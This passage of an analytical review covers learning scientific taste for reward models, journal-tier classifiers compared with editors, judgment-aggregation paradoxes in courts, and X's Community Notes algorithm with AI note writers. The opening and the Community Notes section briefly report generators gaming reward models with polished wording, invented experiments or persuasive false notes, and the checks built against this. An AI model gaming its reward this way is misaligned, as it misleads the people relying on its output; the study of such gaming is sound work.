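A generator can raise its score with polished wording or claims about experiments that never took place, so a second model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it, and a third deducts points for false claims, lack of novelty and other faults. The team tested versions that each lacked one part of the system, using one of the language models as both the source of taste and the final judge. The full system beat the version without the fault-checking model in 69 of 76 comparisons, and the version without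 the personal reward model in 51. General standards of quality thus mattered more than personal taste, at least for this judge. Optimising for a learned taste without such checks produced ideas that the model with that taste mostly rejected.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, object that citations reflect the taste of a population, not any particular scientist's. Two researchers may agree that one proposal is more novel and another more widely applicable, yet choose differently. The team's system scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. It starts with shared weights for the criteria, then adjusts the weights for each researcher and adds rules for particular circumstances.

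The "hindsight" in the title refers to how the shared part is trained. A teacher model is given information about what happened after a proposal, including results, citations and follow-up work. It uses this information to improve the written instructions of a student model, which is given only what was known when the proposal was made. Later events therefore help train the system but do not directly define taste.

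Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 choices for the system to learn from and 10 more to test it. Its accuracy, weighted by how confident the researchers were, was 0.693, compared with 0.642 for the best rival method. The shared weights and rules alone reached 0.680, so with only 70 test choices, the improvement from personalisation amounts to about one choice. Starting from the judge built by Tong and colleagues gave 0.644, which is three or four choices below 0.693.

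Two of the researchers judged the same ten pairs and disagreed on five. A single ranking can match only one of them on each of those five, so it can match at most 15 of their 20 choices. This limit applies to any community standard, including one based on citations. The personalised system is meant to exceed the limit but has not yet done so. It matched 14 choices, up from 11 before it had learned anything about the two researchers, and on three pairs it matched both researchers' opposing choices, which no single ranking could do.

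Personal models address part of Nguyen's complaint because they fit values to the individual. But Nguyen also wants people to keep adjusting their values as they learn. Gu and colleagues fix each reward model before they train the generator, so the reward model keeps rewarding whatever the researcher liked when rating those 2,000 ideas. Fan and colleagues let the system learn from each new choice. With a smaller language model, its accuracy rose from 0.538 with no choices to 0.648 after 13, then fell to 0.613 after 15.

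## A model trained on journal tiers compared with journal editors

A journal's decision to accept a paper, unlike a citation count, is an institutional verdict. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, trained language models on thousands of published papers and compared them with working editors. The models were much better than the editors at judging from a short description how prestigious a journal had published a new paper. Gong and colleagues conclude that a field's publication record holds a shared taste that no single member can state or reliably apply. If so, a developer who paid editors to compare pairs of papers might never recover the taste contained in the journals' archives.

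### From papers to pitches

The main experiment used published management research papers. A language model condensed each one into a "pitch" of 120 to 150 words, covering the problem, the gap in earlier work, the research question, the approach and the claimed contribution. The team instructed the model not to make weak ideas sound stronger. The pitches omit results, detailed methods, authors and journals, but some clues to the method remain. One sample pitch mentions a two-by-two experiment, and another mentions a three-wave survey of employees and their partners.

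Gong and colleagues labelled each pitch according to the journal that published the paper. They sorted 19 journals into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited) based on the journals' standing in the field and in universities' tenure and promotion decisions. The six exceptional journals include *Administrative Science Quarterly*, and the five limited ones include the *Journal of Managerial Psychology*. Every paper in a journal gets the same label, however good or bad it is by that journal's standards.

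The team then fine-tuned four models on 4,479 pitches from 2020 to 2025. Each model takes a pitch and outputs a probability for each tier, and training raises the probability of the correct tier. The training used no comparisons between papers and no Bradley-Terry scores, so it isn't preference learning in the strict sense. Training all four models cost less than $300 in total.

The test used 120 pitches from papers published after June 2025, 30 from each tier, so guessing would get 25% right. The team repeated the experiment in seven other fields, with 200 test pitches in each.

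| Field | Training pitches | Same model before fine-tuning | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2,476 | 31.5% | 85.5% |
| Economics | 5,593 | 25.5% | 69.5% |
| Communication | 2,587 | 31.5% | 67.5% |
| Sociology | 2,094 | 28.0% | 65.5% |
| Management | 4,479 | 26.7% | 59.2% |
| Political science | 2,931 | 24.5% | 58.5% |
| Business and finance | 4,550 | 26.0% | 55.5% |
| Public administration | 2,251 | 23.5% | 55.0% |

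Picking the best model in each field by its test score slightly inflates the results. In management, though, all four models scored between 55.0% and 59.2%.

### Forty-eight editors take the test

Forty-eight editors and editorial board members of leading management journals each rated eight of the test pitches, and 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers rated about 15 each. Eleven general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, took the test in March 2026. All three groups used the same written criteria, which stressed novelty and usefulness.

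| Judge | Correct tier | Pitches counted |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average | 31.1% | 120 |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% | About 15 each |
| Editors, individually | 36.2% | 8 each |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% | 103 |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% | 89 |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% | 120 |

One of Gong and colleagues' figures looks wrong. They report that individual junior researchers averaged 25.3% before people who rushed were excluded and 31.7% afterwards. But the exclusion removed only one of 175 people, which can't have raised the average by six points.

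The editors' vote leaves out 31 pitches on which they tied. This matters little, because counting all 120 pitches lowers their accuracy only to 39.2%. On the 89 pitches without a tie, a combination of two fine-tuned models was correct on 56 and the editors on 37. A more serious worry is that only about three editors rated each pitch. However, about 21 junior researchers also rated each one, and their vote was no more accurate than the editors'. The junior researchers' accuracy stopped improving at around ten raters.

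### Agreeing on the order but not the tiers

Editors agreed on a pitch's tier only slightly more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.047. Their Krippendorff's alpha was higher, at 0.307. Alpha is also 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it counts disagreements between neighbouring tiers as smaller than those between distant tiers. The editors roughly agreed on which ideas were better, but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places.

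The test gives credit only for the exact tier, which puts people at a disadvantage if they know that top journals reject at least 90% of submissions. An editor who ranked all 120 pitches perfectly but called 10% of them exceptional, 30% strong, 40% fair and 20% limited would get only 84 right, or 70%, even though she would pick the better pitch in every pairwise comparison. The real editors were also sparing with the top tier. Pitches rated exceptional by their vote were in fact exceptional 63% of the time, but these made up only 23% of all the exceptional pitches. The fine-tuned models had learned from data in which the tiers were about equally common, as they were in the test.

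Majority voting also throws away the order of the tiers. If three editors choose exceptional, strong and fair, the vote is a tie, although their average is plainly strong. Averages would have used the editors' opinions better, and larger panels would then have helped more. If r is the correlation between two editors' ratings, the average of k editors has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

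Taking 0.307 as r gives 0.57 for three editors and 0.90 for 21. It is unknown whether the more stable ranking would match the journals' tiers, because the team never had 21 editors rate a pitch, and it combined the junior researchers' ratings by voting, as it did the editors'.

Comparisons avoid the boundary problem. Gong and colleagues gave four models 300 pairs of pitches from different tiers and asked which pitch in each pair was stronger.

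| Pairs | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | GPT-4.1, untuned | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 84.3% | 76.0% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| Fair against strong | 84.0% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| Strong against exceptional | 64.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 50.0% |

The fine-tuned model did best on the pairs, although it had never trained on pairs. But the untuned GPT-4.1 got 76.0% of them right, compared with only 32.5% of the tiers. General-purpose models could therefore already tell fairly well which ideas end up in better journals, and mostly lacked the boundaries between tiers. This undercuts the paper's claim that fine-tuning recovers a judgement "inaccessible" to them. At the top boundary, where a leading journal's decision is hardest, even the fine-tuned model was right less than two-thirds of the time.

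The editors never judged the pairs. Their judgments are the most important missing result for preference learning, because examiners who disagree about marks often agree about which of two exam scripts is better.

### How a noisy process leaves a useful record

Low agreement is normal in peer review. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) reports a reliability of 0.193 between reviewers at *PLOS ONE*, a journal that asks them to assess only whether research is sound. It compares this with an average of 0.17 across 48 earlier studies, most of which covered journals that also consider importance. The comparison is rough because the first number is a correlation and the second a kappa, but differing views of importance can't fully explain why reviewers disagree.

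Whole committees also disagree. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about 25% of them, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%. About half the variation in reviewers' scores came from subjective opinion.

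A record of such decisions can still contain patterns that no editor knows. Suppose 60% of papers with a certain feature reach a top journal, compared with 40% of papers without it. An editor who handles a few dozen papers a year could easily miss the difference. Across 4,479 papers, half with the feature and half without, the 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about three points. A model can find and combine many such patterns. But averaging over many decisions cancels only independent errors, so if editors share a preference for a fashionable topic with no bearing on merit, the model would learn that preference just as well.

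A model trained on editors' separate opinions could do the same averaging. Gong and colleagues compared a model that had learned from thousands of labels with panels of about three people who had seen none. That comparison shows that a large record beats a small panel, but not that the journals' procedure produces knowledge that the editors' own judgements lack. Testing the larger claim would require training one model on the journals' tiers and another on several thousand comparisons of the same pitches made by editors, then testing both on an outcome that neither had trained on.

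Gong and colleagues attribute the record's value partly to "iterated consensus". *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) provides some evidence on whether discussion adds information. It describes a second NeurIPS experiment, from 2021, in which two committees considered 882 papers. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after, so discussion barely brought the committees closer together.

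At ICLR in 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied and reviewers talked. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the typical changes in scores without adding any new information about the papers. The correlation rose to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real replies sometimes correct a reviewer's mistake, which the simulation can't capture. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat reviewers' agreement after discussion as proof of better judgement.

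### Predicting the journal

Gong and colleagues asked the editors to rate the quality of each idea, but trained the models to predict where the paper had appeared. A model can do this without judging quality if a pitch's subject reveals the journal. Psychology had one of the smallest training sets and by far the highest accuracy. Its top tier includes *Psychological Bulletin* and the *Annual Review of Psychology*, which mostly publish reviews of earlier research. *Psychological Methods* is in the strong tier, the *Journal of Happiness Studies* in the fair tier and *Ecopsychology* in the limited tier. A model could predict these tiers by recognising a literature review or a study of happiness, whereas an editor asked about quality has no reason to rate a study lower for being about happiness.

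Results in economics fit this explanation. The best model correctly identified 74% of the fair pitches and 80% of the limited ones, and when it assigned either label, it was right more than 90% of the time. Many journals in those tiers have a narrow subject, such as population, farming or post-Soviet politics. The model correctly identified only 46% of the pitches from the five exceptional journals, which publish on almost anything in economics. Management journals overlap more in subject, but *Leadership Quarterly* is in the fair tier and the *Strategic Management Journal* is in the exceptional one, so subject probably helps the model there too.

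The team tried to rule out reliance on superficial patterns by cutting each pitch to a sentence or two. GPT-4.1 still identified the correct tier 49.2% of the time, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell to 33.3%. But a sentence is enough to reveal a pitch's subject, so the models could still have relied on that.

Better evidence for a general taste comes from testing models outside the field they were trained on. GPT-4.1 improved from 29.5% to 43.5% on economics after training only on management. Some of this gain may have come from learning to use all four labels, since the untuned version never labelled a management pitch "limited". Across all seven other fields, the management-trained GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9% and three smaller models 32% to 33%, compared with 65.3% for the best models trained on each field. Most of what these models learned was therefore specific to a field. Testing them on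 pitches about the same subject from different tiers, much as Tong and colleagues did with citations, would show how much of this field-specific learning was about merit.

Even without the problem of subject, a journal's tier is a poor way to grade the editors' answers. Authors decide where to submit, and journals reject good ideas with weak data. An editor could correctly judge an idea exceptional even if the paper ended up in a minor journal because of a badly designed survey, which she would have read about in real reviewing.

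Gong and colleagues don't settle what the label means. They call publication outcomes a proxy for quality and acknowledge that journals favour incremental work, which fits reading the label as evidence of quality. But they also write, in the same paragraph, that where nobody can verify quality, long-run consensus is "the operational definition of taste". If consensus defined taste, it couldn't be biased against original ideas. The evidential reading is more plausible here, and on that reading 59.2% measures agreement with a fallible process. Showing that the models have better taste than editors would take evidence from outside the journals' decisions, such as whether the findings held up.

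### Written criteria and reasoning

The general-purpose models had detailed criteria and still did badly, which Gong and colleagues take as a sign that scientific taste can be conveyed through examples but not through written rules. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) found something similar in finance. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, they had GPT-4o referee 276 conference papers and checked which ones three leading journals published within two years. Its scores for correctness and clear writing predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. The pattern held when GPT-4o was given a referee guide that stressed importance, and it also held for GPT-5.

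Gong and colleagues' pitches contain almost nothing about correctness, so the general-purpose models had to rely on the kind of judgement that failed in finance. But the finance result isn't conclusive, because only about 18 of the 276 papers were published in the three journals, too few to detect a modest link with originality.

Gong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before they answer. These models found the correct tier 40.3% of the time, well below the models trained directly on labels. The team suggests that explicit reasoning can override sound intuitions. But training gave a reward of 1 for the correct tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one, provided the answer matched the reasoning. A model that couldn't tell the tiers apart would average 0.40 by always answering "strong" and 0.325 by always answering "exceptional". Training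 therefore encouraged cautious answers, while the test gave no credit for a neighbouring tier.

The comparison is cleaner for GPT-5.5, because only the amount of reasoning was meant to differ. On 1,520 pitches from all eight fields, it was right 32.3% of the time without reasoning and 31.2% with a lot of reasoning. Reasoning therefore neither supplied the judgement that the untuned model lacked nor made it much less accurate. Tong and colleagues' citation judge also reasoned in writing and did well after training, so these results don't show that taste and reasoning are incompatible.

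### A standard that moves

To see how long a learned standard lasts, Gong and colleagues trained models on 3,368 pitches from 2015 to 2020 and tested them on the same papers from after June 2025. The Qwen3-30B trained on these older pitches chose the correct tier 46.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the version trained on recent papers. It rated about 50% more pitches exceptional than it should have. They think the standard rose as submissions grew and acceptance rates fell, while the signs of a good idea stayed the same.

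If the only change were a higher standard for the top tier, the older model would still rank ideas correctly, and making it stricter about that tier would restore most of its accuracy. The team doesn't report trying this. The older model also had a quarter fewer training examples, which may explain part of the gap. Some questions that were fresh in 2018 may also have become routine by 2025, and a model trained on 2018's best papers would still rate them as exceptional.

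Which explanation is right matters for preference learning. A reward model fitted to pairs of papers from the same year learns only which papers are better, so it has no quality threshold that could go out of date. Its rankings would still go out of date if editors came to want different ideas.

A label can also become less informative over time, as ICLR's ratings did. Arbuzov and colleagues found that the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 for the 2023 conference to 40,458 for 2027, while the estimated correlation between two reviewers' underlying opinions of a paper fell from 0.27 to 0.19. Through 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, but they gave fewer high ratings. As a result, more papers scored near the cutoff, where ordinary disagreement between reviewers determines the outcome.

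In simulations based on these ratings, a paper in the top tenth had a 13% chance of rejection in 2023 and a 25% chance in 2027. The simulations rank papers by the opinion that reviewers share, since nobody can observe a paper's true quality. Most of the decline in reliability between 2026 and 2027 came from using fewer reviews per paper and a rating scale with four levels instead of six. A developer who trained a model on ICLR decisions from all five years would give equal weight to labels that carried different amounts of information, partly because the rating scale changed.

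### If the model does the screening

Gong and colleagues propose that journals let such a model handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to reviewers. Journals could use the help. Lu and colleagues report that submissions to *Organization Science*, one of the journals in Gong and colleagues' top tier, rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT. Journals haven't agreed on what to allow. The *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft reports with AI, while *Contemporary Accounting Research* bans reviewers from using it.

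In management, the combined models' twelve most confident predictions were all correct. But the test contained equal numbers of pitches from each tier, unlike any journal's submissions. The combined models found 23 of the 30 exceptional pitches and mislabeled 15 of the other 90 as exceptional. Suppose that 50 of a journal's 1,000 submissions deserve the top tier. At the same rates, the models would pick about 38 of them and 158 others, so four in five of their choices would be wrong. They could still help an editor decide what to read first, but they would be a bad way to decide what to publish.

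Screening would also change the record from which later models learn. Editors would never judge the papers the model rejects, so the next training set would reflect the model's choices as well as the editors'. Gong and colleagues recommend retraining periodically as standards change, but after a few rounds of screening, retraining would partly copy the previous model. If journals had begun screening in 2020 with a model trained on the preceding five years, it might have slowed the changes that made the 2015–2020 model inaccurate.

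Editors would still formally be in charge, but whoever chose the training years and drew up the tiers would set much of the standard. Gong and colleagues put *Quantitative Economics* in the bottom tier of economics and *Econometrica* in the top tier, although the same society publishes both. A model trained on that list learns to mark down ideas like those in *Quantitative Economics*, regardless of what economists think of them.

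A journal could limit these effects by sending a random tenth of its submissions straight to editors who can't see the model's score. Their decisions would provide fresh labels and show how often the model rejects papers that editors would have wanted. This would use some of the reviewers' time that the journal was trying to save, and it would work only if the editors hadn't already learned their standards from the papers the model let through.

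## A court and a rating system whose verdicts are not majority votes

A reward model usually learns from individual people's opinions, while the models trained on journal tiers learned from institutions' decisions. The difference matters most when an institution reaches a decision that most of its members would reject if asked separately, which can happen on a court even when nobody makes a mistake.

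### Three judges and a contract

Suppose a company sues a supplier before three judges. The supplier is liable only if there was a valid contract and the supplier broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Did the supplier break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge reasons correctly. The supplier wins by two to one if the court counts votes on liability, but loses if it counts votes on each point and then applies the law. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager named this the doctrinal paradox.

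A reward model fitted to the three verdicts would score "not liable" higher than "liable" by ln 2, or about 0.69, because it has two-thirds of the votes. More judges splitting the same way would only make this estimate more certain.

Replacing the Bradley-Terry model with another formula wouldn't help either. Suppose Judge 3 now thinks that the contract was valid but the supplier kept to it. Judge 3's verdict is still "not liable", so the three verdicts don't change. But most of the judges now think the supplier kept to the contract, so a court that votes on each point would clear the supplier. The court can therefore reach either decision with the same three verdicts, so no rule that uses only the verdicts can match it in both cases.

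Individual verdicts can even be unanimous. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though each point has a two-to-one majority in its favour. A reward model fitted to their verdicts would be trained only on votes against the sacrifice, and further training would widen its score gap against the sacrifice without limit.

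### Dinner and damages

In some settings, it is perverse to impose a decision that nobody wants. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, imagine three friends choosing a restaurant. Patricia prefers a bistro and Lisa prefers a rib restaurant, both because of the food. Jane thinks the ribs are better but votes for the bistro because it is round the corner. Two of the three care most about food, and two of the three think the ribs are better, so voting on each point would send them to the rib restaurant. Sensible friends would go to the bistro anyway.

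Kornhauser and Sager explain the difference by separating preferences from judgements. Jane has the final say on what she prefers, and she need not reconsider when she learns that Lisa disagrees. A judge who finds that a contract was valid can be wrong, because the contract's validity depends on a standard outside the judge's own mind. Preference learning suits the choice of restaurant well because the friends' reasons don't matter to what the group should do, but judges' reasons might matter to what a court should do.

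If a verdict is evidence about what happened, the better method is the one that is right more often. Suppose each judge is right about each point 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. A panel of three then reaches the correct verdict this often:

| The truth | Voting on the verdict | Voting on each point |
|---|---|---|
| Valid contract, and the supplier broke it | 49% | 61% |
| Only one of the two is true | 89% | 83% |
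| Neither is true | 98% | 95% |

Voting on the verdict does badly when the supplier is liable, because a judge must get both points right to find it liable. It does slightly better when the supplier isn't liable, because a judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Which method a court should use depends on how many defendants are liable and how bad it is to condemn one who isn't.

*The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) likewise concludes that neither method is always superior. It proposes that judges who notice the paradox should discuss it and hold a "metavote" on how to count, considering, for example, how serious the consequences are and whether the outcome or the reasoning matters more.

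American appellate courts normally vote on the outcome, so the supplier would probably win. A majority must agree on the outcome but not on the reasons, and sometimes no set of reasons gets a majority. But judges occasionally depart from this practice. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the US Supreme Court reviewed a murder conviction from a trial in which the jury had heard the defendant's confession. Five of the nine justices would have upheld the conviction if each had followed their own views on every point. One of them, Anthony Kennedy, thought the confession was voluntary but accepted the majority's finding that it had been coerced. He then agreed with four colleagues that it could have affected the verdict, and his vote gave the defendant a new trial.

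### Why a better voting rule won't fix it

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of at least two people who judge at least two separate propositions, such as "the contract was valid" and "the supplier broke it", along with the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim. Each person takes a position on every proposition, never contradicts herself and accepts whatever follows from her other judgements. The group wants a rule for turning its members' judgements into collective ones, and the rule should meet three conditions:

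- It works for every possible combination of such members (universal domain).
- It gives the same result if members swap views with each other (anonymity).
- The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition (systematicity).

No rule that meets all three conditions can guarantee that the group will be as rational as its members. For some combination of the members' views, the group will contradict itself, leave a question undecided, or reject something that follows from its own judgements.

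This theorem can apply even if a developer never holds a vote. If she uses the judges' answers to fit a separate score to each proposition and treats any positive score as a yes, her method meets all three conditions. In the contract case, it affirms both points but denies liability.

A group can avoid inconsistent verdicts by giving up one of the conditions. A court that votes on each point gives up systematicity, because it derives its finding on liability from those votes instead of voting on liability directly. A group that lets its chair settle hard cases gives up anonymity. A group can also require a large majority and leave questions open when neither side reaches it. With three propositions, List and Pettit's formula requires support from more than two-thirds of the members. A panel of three would therefore have to be unanimous, and the judges in the contract case would decide nothing.

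*Five to Four*, an essay on why courts decide cases by bare majority, notes that critics sometimes call democratic majorities incoherent. If that criticism is right, it may also apply to appellate courts.

### What makes a ruling law

The supplier becomes liable when the court gives judgment, however the judges count their votes and however many people think it should be liable. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of this kind of authority in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A legal system has what he called a rule of recognition, which sets the tests a rule must pass to count as law, such as enactment by parliament. The rule of recognition exists because officials use it and criticise colleagues who depart from it. A statute that passes the tests is valid even if most people dislike it. Legal validity is therefore a status conferred by rules, as is being a prizewinner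 or counting as money.

Hart also explained why a final ruling can still be wrong. In most games the scorer's decision is final, but the scorer is applying a scoring rule and may misapply it. Hart contrasted this with an imaginary game of "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. He thought courts were like scorers in ordinary games. The constitutive reading therefore fits the supplier's obligation to pay, which the judgment creates, while the evidential reading fits whether the judges understood the law correctly.

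Courts also follow precedent, so the order of cases can change the result. Suppose the same three judges had ruled a year earlier, by two to one, that an identical contract was valid. Judge 3 disagreed then and still does, but now has to follow the ruling. Judge 3 also thinks the supplier broke the contract, so the vote on liability becomes two to one against the supplier, even though no judge has changed her mind.

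If both points had come up together and the court had voted on the outcome, the supplier would have won. Later judges would have struggled to say what the case had settled, because the two judges who cleared the supplier did so for different reasons, and a majority rejected each reason. American courts have no agreed method for finding the binding part of a decision. According to *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023), the Supreme Court has recently described it in four ways, which range from only the claim that this outcome follows from these facts to any step in the reasoning that led to the outcome.

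*Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986) argues that a court will be consistent if each of its judges is consistent from case to case. But whether its decisions form a coherent body of law also depends on how well the judges' ideas of coherence fit together.

### Asking about each point separately

A developer could reply that the training data were too coarse. Instead of asking judges who should win, she could ask them which answer is better on each point. This works in the contract case. One model learns a gap of +0.69 in favour of a valid contract, another learns +0.69 in favour of a breach, and under the law the two together make the supplier liable. The pairwise format therefore does not cause the paradox.

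However, the developer has to combine the two results in the right way. If she multiplies the probabilities, she gets 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%, which is below half, so she clears the supplier. If she adds the scores, strong support on one point can make up for failure on the other. For example, 95% support for a valid contract and 40% for a breach give scores of +2.94 and −0.41, for a total of +2.54, although most judges found no breach. To match the court, she must turn each score into a yes or no and then require two yeses, a requirement that comes from contract law and not from the comparisons.

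The developer also has to decide which questions count as premises. List and Pettit warn that the propositions themselves don't settle this, because one person's conclusion may be another's premise. A judge who is certain that the supplier did nothing wrong may take this as a reason to doubt that the contract was valid. Kennedy's vote raises another difficulty because he took a position on the last question only after accepting the court's answer to an earlier one. To capture votes like his, the developer would have to put the questions in order and tell each judge how the others had voted. She would then be running the court's procedure herself and using the comparisons to collect the votes.

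Training on the court's final decisions, an institutional trace like the journal tiers, would be simpler. A model with a full account of the facts could learn how the court decides without anyone specifying the premises. But ordinary training doesn't account for the authority that one decision has over others. Suppose a court decides 90 similar cases for suppliers, a higher court overrules it, and the next 10 cases go against suppliers. A model that pools all 100 gives the next claimant against a supplier a 10% chance of winning, whereas a lawyer would ignore the first 90 cases. The developer could remove those cases or give the model the higher court's ruling to read, but she would need to know which court outranks which, and that depends on the rule of recognition.

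### An algorithm that confers a status

Community Notes, on the social network X, is an institution whose verdicts come from an aggregation rule other than majority vote, without judges or hearings. Contributors write short notes that correct a post or add context to it, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A published algorithm then gives about one note in ten the status "Currently Rated Helpful", and X shows these notes to everybody under the post.

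The core of the algorithm, a method called matrix factorisation, predicts how person u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(u) is how generous this rater is compared with others. The last term represents viewpoint. The algorithm places every rater and note on a single axis, and the product of their positions is positive when the two are on the same side. The axis has no preset meaning, but in practice it roughly follows political left and right. The remaining term, i(n), is the note's helpfulness score, which is the approval the other terms don't explain.

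Suppose X's contributors fall into two camps, at +1 and −1 on the axis, and everyone's baseline, μ + i(u), is 0.3. Eighty people from one camp and twenty from the other rate two notes.

| | Larger camp's average | Smaller camp's average | Overall average | Viewpoint, f(n) | Score, i(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Bridging note | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

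The partisan note has the higher average and would win a majority vote, but the formula attributes most of its support to raters' viewpoints. The size of the camps does not affect the scores in this example. A reward model that pooled the ratings would rank the partisan note first, as a Borda count does when the larger camp supplies most of the comparisons. Community Notes can rank the notes differently because it records who gave each rating.

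Real ratings are messier, so the algorithm looks for the values that best predict the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on the scores as on the viewpoint terms (0.15 against 0.03). *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that this difference makes the algorithm attribute as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint, so a high score means that a note appealed to people with different views.

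To be published on X, a note needs a score of at least 0.40, a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and a pass on several other checks, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). A note that scores −0.08 or lower becomes "Currently Rated Not Helpful", according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Notes in between need more ratings. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model, with a threshold of 0.51, that can publish notes with fewer ratings. A note's status can change for two weeks, after which X locks it.

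### When a helpful rating hurts

The penalty also holds back notes that few people have rated. Laprevotte shows that a note's score is roughly

score = average unexplained approval × k / (k + 8.97)

where k is the number of ratings. The bridging note has an average of 0.45, so it needs 72 ratings to reach 0.40, however evenly the camps support it. Among 529,847 unpublished notes that passed the algorithm's other main checks, Laprevotte found that about a third had a high enough average but too few ratings. Many had almost stopped attracting them.

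Unlike a vote in favour in a majority vote, a "helpful" rating can make a note lose its status. Suppose the 73rd rating of the bridging note is "helpful", but comes from a rater so generous that the formula already predicted 0.8. The rating adds only 0.2 of unexplained approval while raising k by one, so the score falls from 0.4001 to 0.398.

Despite these quirks, the ratings contain nearly everything needed to reproduce the verdicts. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refitted a version of the formula to public data and used the new scores to separate the notes X had published from those it had rejected. The scores reached 0.993 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.880 when the comparison group also included notes that needed more ratings. This is unsurprising, since X had calculated the statuses from the same ratings in a similar way, but the judges' verdicts in the contract case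 couldn't have been reproduced like this.

The status doesn't guarantee that a note is true, because both camps can make the same mistake, but it does seem to be decent evidence of accuracy, at least on some subjects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of notes about Covid vaccines, 97% of which were entirely accurate.

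### Training a model to bridge

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting AI models write notes while only people rate them. They also proposed training the models on the ratings, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. Tong and colleagues later used the same name for a different method, which trains on citation counts. In Li and colleagues' version, a reward model predicts how various types of contributor would rate a draft. The reward is the helpfulness score that those ratings would produce.

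This design copies the institution's procedure instead of pooling its members' opinions. Its weakness is that the model learns to please simulated raters. Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, warn that the model might learn to write persuasive but false notes, or settle into a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest also rewarding drafts that try something new.

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters near the middle of the axis scored the AI notes about ten points higher out of 100. The advantage was about the same among raters on the left, but only about one point among those on the right. Yet 13% of the AI notes became publicly visible, compared with 18% of the human notes. The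 AI notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, so the penalty on notes with few ratings probably explains much of the gap. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

That writer relied on prompts and web searches, so its results provide little evidence about training on community feedback. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe the Community Writer, which includes a version of the Grok language model trained further on what contributors had found helpful. Another model predicts whether a draft will earn the helpful status and discards weak ones, and a third deletes published drafts when early ratings look bad. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of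 those that became helpful, while using 22% of contributors' ratings.

These impressive figures are for the whole system and don't isolate the effect of training. The Community Writer also chooses promising posts, uses an ordinary version of Grok for some notes and stops collecting ratings on the notes it deletes. Miller and colleagues don't compare the two versions of Grok, or say whether the training reward simulated different types of rater, as Li and colleagues had proposed.

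Since February 2026, contributors have also been able to suggest changes to notes that Grok drafts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of such notes. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context. The suggestions that improved a draft's score the most challenged its main claim, an objection that a single rating can't convey. But these notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people took part.

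### Precedents for notes

Laprevotte proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a kind of precedent. A new note would qualify if its ratings were at least as strong as those of five notes that X had already published, on eight measures that include support and opposition from each camp. It would also have to still qualify with one more hostile rating added, and it would be ruled out if any rejected note had evidence at least as strong. Unlike a court's precedents, the five notes would not have to be about the same subject as the new note.

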